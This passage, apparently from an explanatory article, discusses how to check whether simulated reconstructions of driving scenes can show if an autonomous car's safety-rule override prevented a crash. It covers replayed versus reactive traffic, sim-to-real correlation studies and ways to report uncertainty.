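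The score still reached 0.58 to 0.64 when the researchers used images from a different drive with a similar event, although those images were much further from the correct ones. A high score can therefore indicate that a car appeared without showing that it was the right car in the right place. The graphics also differed from both models' training images, so the models might do better on real footage.

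For overrides, the test is easier than the real task in two ways. First, its vehicles all follow fixed scripts, so none of them react to the car's new behaviour. The researchers justify this by limiting the prediction to one second, about the time a human driver needs to react. Second, they fixed the car's new path in advance, whereas in a reconstruction the planner chooses its path from the generated images. If the model leaves out another vehicle, the planner may drive through the place where that vehicle should be.

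### How other drivers would have reacted

After the first second or so, the result depends increasingly on other people, and replayed traffic can't react.

*OnCue* (Ma, Song et al., 2026) measured how much this can distort a result. OnCue adds hidden hazards to recorded traffic, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and uses safe responses to them as training examples. The researchers gave two learned planners, LatentDriver and PlanT, further training either on recorded driving alone or on a mixture that included these examples. They then tested the planners in 148 encounters from real logs, with no added hazards. In 109 of these encounters, the other vehicle was following the planner's car.

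At first the researchers replayed the other vehicles exactly as recorded. They then repeated the test but let a following vehicle brake at up to 3.4 m/s², with a delay of either 0.1 or 1 second in what its driver could see:

| Planner and training | Contact in pure replay | Followers see the car 0.1 s late | Followers see the car 1 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentDriver, recorded driving | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
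| LatentDriver, with OnCue | 23.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| PlanT, recorded driving | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| PlanT, with OnCue | 34.2% | 2.5% | 11.3% |

When the other vehicle's motion was simply replayed, training on OnCue's examples made PlanT about 14 times as likely to touch that vehicle. When following vehicles could react quickly, the training made contact less than twice as likely. Planners trained on the examples slowed down or stopped more often, and a replayed follower couldn't brake in response, so it drove into them.

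These contacts can't all be dismissed as simulation errors. With the longer delay, PlanT's rate was still 11.3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the version without the examples. In one of the three training runs, the car had braked harder than the followers' 3.4 m/s² limit before 10 of its 13 rear contacts. Some of these stops might have caused real crashes, but the number can't be determined from this experiment, because changing one assumption about the followers raised the rate from 2.5 to 11.3 percent.

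Learned traffic models improve on replay, but they also have trouble with unfamiliar behaviour. For *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 2,636 scenarios in which the automated car departs from its recorded path in ways other drivers could reasonably handle. Under replay, the car collided with another road user in 83 percent of them. The best traffic models reduced the average number of vehicles per scenario that hit the car through their own fault from 0.98 to about 0.14.

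That is still roughly one such collision for every seven scenarios. When the same models controlled every vehicle, including the automated car, there was only about one for every hundred. The models had learned to continue recorded traffic, and did much worse when one car behaved differently. Matching the recordings more closely did not guarantee better reactions. A model called MTR matched recorded positions less closely than one called CTG, yet MTR's vehicles hit the automated car less than a quarter as often.

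A traffic model can also hide crashes if its simulated drivers are too accommodating. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hagedorn and colleagues, who replaced nuPlan traffic based on the Intelligent Driver Model with a learned model. Planners looked worse in the learned traffic, and their ranking changed. An override might therefore look unnecessary only because the simulated drivers are unusually good at getting out of the way.

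### Simulated and real drives compared

The most useful check is to run the same software in a real situation and in its reconstruction, then compare the results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this at NVIDIA with 138 episodes at intersections and 75 on curvy roads, using neural reconstructions of the recorded scenes. The correlation between real and simulated results reached 0.995 for a measure of closest distance.

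They use such pairs to correct simulated results. If F is the real result of an episode, G the simulated result of the same episode and G′ the result of an episode that they only simulated, the estimate is

average of (F − βG) + average of βG′

where β is a weight chosen to reduce the uncertainty. The pairs show how far the simulator is off, and the additional simulations make the estimate more precise. With a correlation of 0.995 and unlimited simulation, the variance falls to about 1 percent of its original value, so the estimate is as precise as if the team had driven about 100 times as many real episodes. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 75 percent.

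This is the best evidence here that reconstructed sensor data can reproduce real outcomes, but it doesn't transfer directly to overrides. An overridden proposal has no real result, F, to pair with the simulation. The correction would have to come from proposals the layer accepted, which are mostly safer. Luo and colleagues also note that their method estimates averages, and that rare extremes and known failures need separate testing.

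Evidence from other simulators is more limited. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt a real urban drive in CARLA and ran a camera-based driving model there. The model's behaviour was closer to the real drive with images reconstructed from the recording than with CARLA's own graphics, but this was a single scenario. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compared a generative simulator with a reconstruction-based one on 501 scenes and found that both ranked the tested driving models in the same order. This agreement supports the ranking, but the two simulators could share an error, and the simulated cars stayed close to their recorded paths.

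*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 used more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data together with safety outcomes, so most can't show whether more realistic images make safety assessments more accurate. The review distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator fails to reveal a real fault, from false alarms, when it produces a failure that wouldn't occur on the road. Research on overrides will underestimate the need for the rule layer if the simulator gives false confidence, and overestimate it if the simulator gives false alarms.

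### Testing and reporting a reconstruction

Analysts can estimate the false-alarm rate from events whose outcome they know. They start the simulation at moments when the rule layer accepted the proposal and check whether it reproduces what the car and the people around it did next. If the simulation produces crashes in 2 percent of cases where the real car drove on safely, and in 3 percent of overrides, about two thirds of the crashes after overrides may be false. The comparison should use proposals that barely passed, because a simulator that is accurate on an empty road may still be inaccurate in a tight merge.

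Real collisions provide the opposite test, since a simulator that can't reproduce them is likely to miss others. For a third check, researchers can run a fully simulated scene with and without the override, as in the world-model study, then see how well their method recovers the outcome without the override from a log of the run with it. This tests the method thoroughly but doesn't test its model of human drivers.

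Because nobody knows how the other driver would have reacted, the simulation should cover many plausible reactions, whereas Waymo's 2020 study used only one. An analyst could vary the driver's delay from half a second to two seconds, along with how hard they brake and whether they swerve, and report the lowest and highest crash rates. If the car crashes under every reasonable assumption, the override very probably prevented a crash. If the rate runs from 5 to 70 percent, the log isn't enough to determine whether it did, and averaging the two figures would hide that uncertainty.

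The result also needs a time limit. For about the first second, the result depends mostly on the planner's software and the car's motion, so replayed traffic is often good enough. Over the next few seconds, it depends increasingly on how other people react. By ten seconds, the simulation shows only one of many possible drives.

A useful report on the cyclist behind the bus might state that, with the rule layer off for three seconds, the simulated car hit the cyclist in 35 to 60 of 100 runs, depending on how quickly the cyclist braked. It would also give the simulator's false collision rate, such as 2 in 100 comparable turns that the real car had completed safely.
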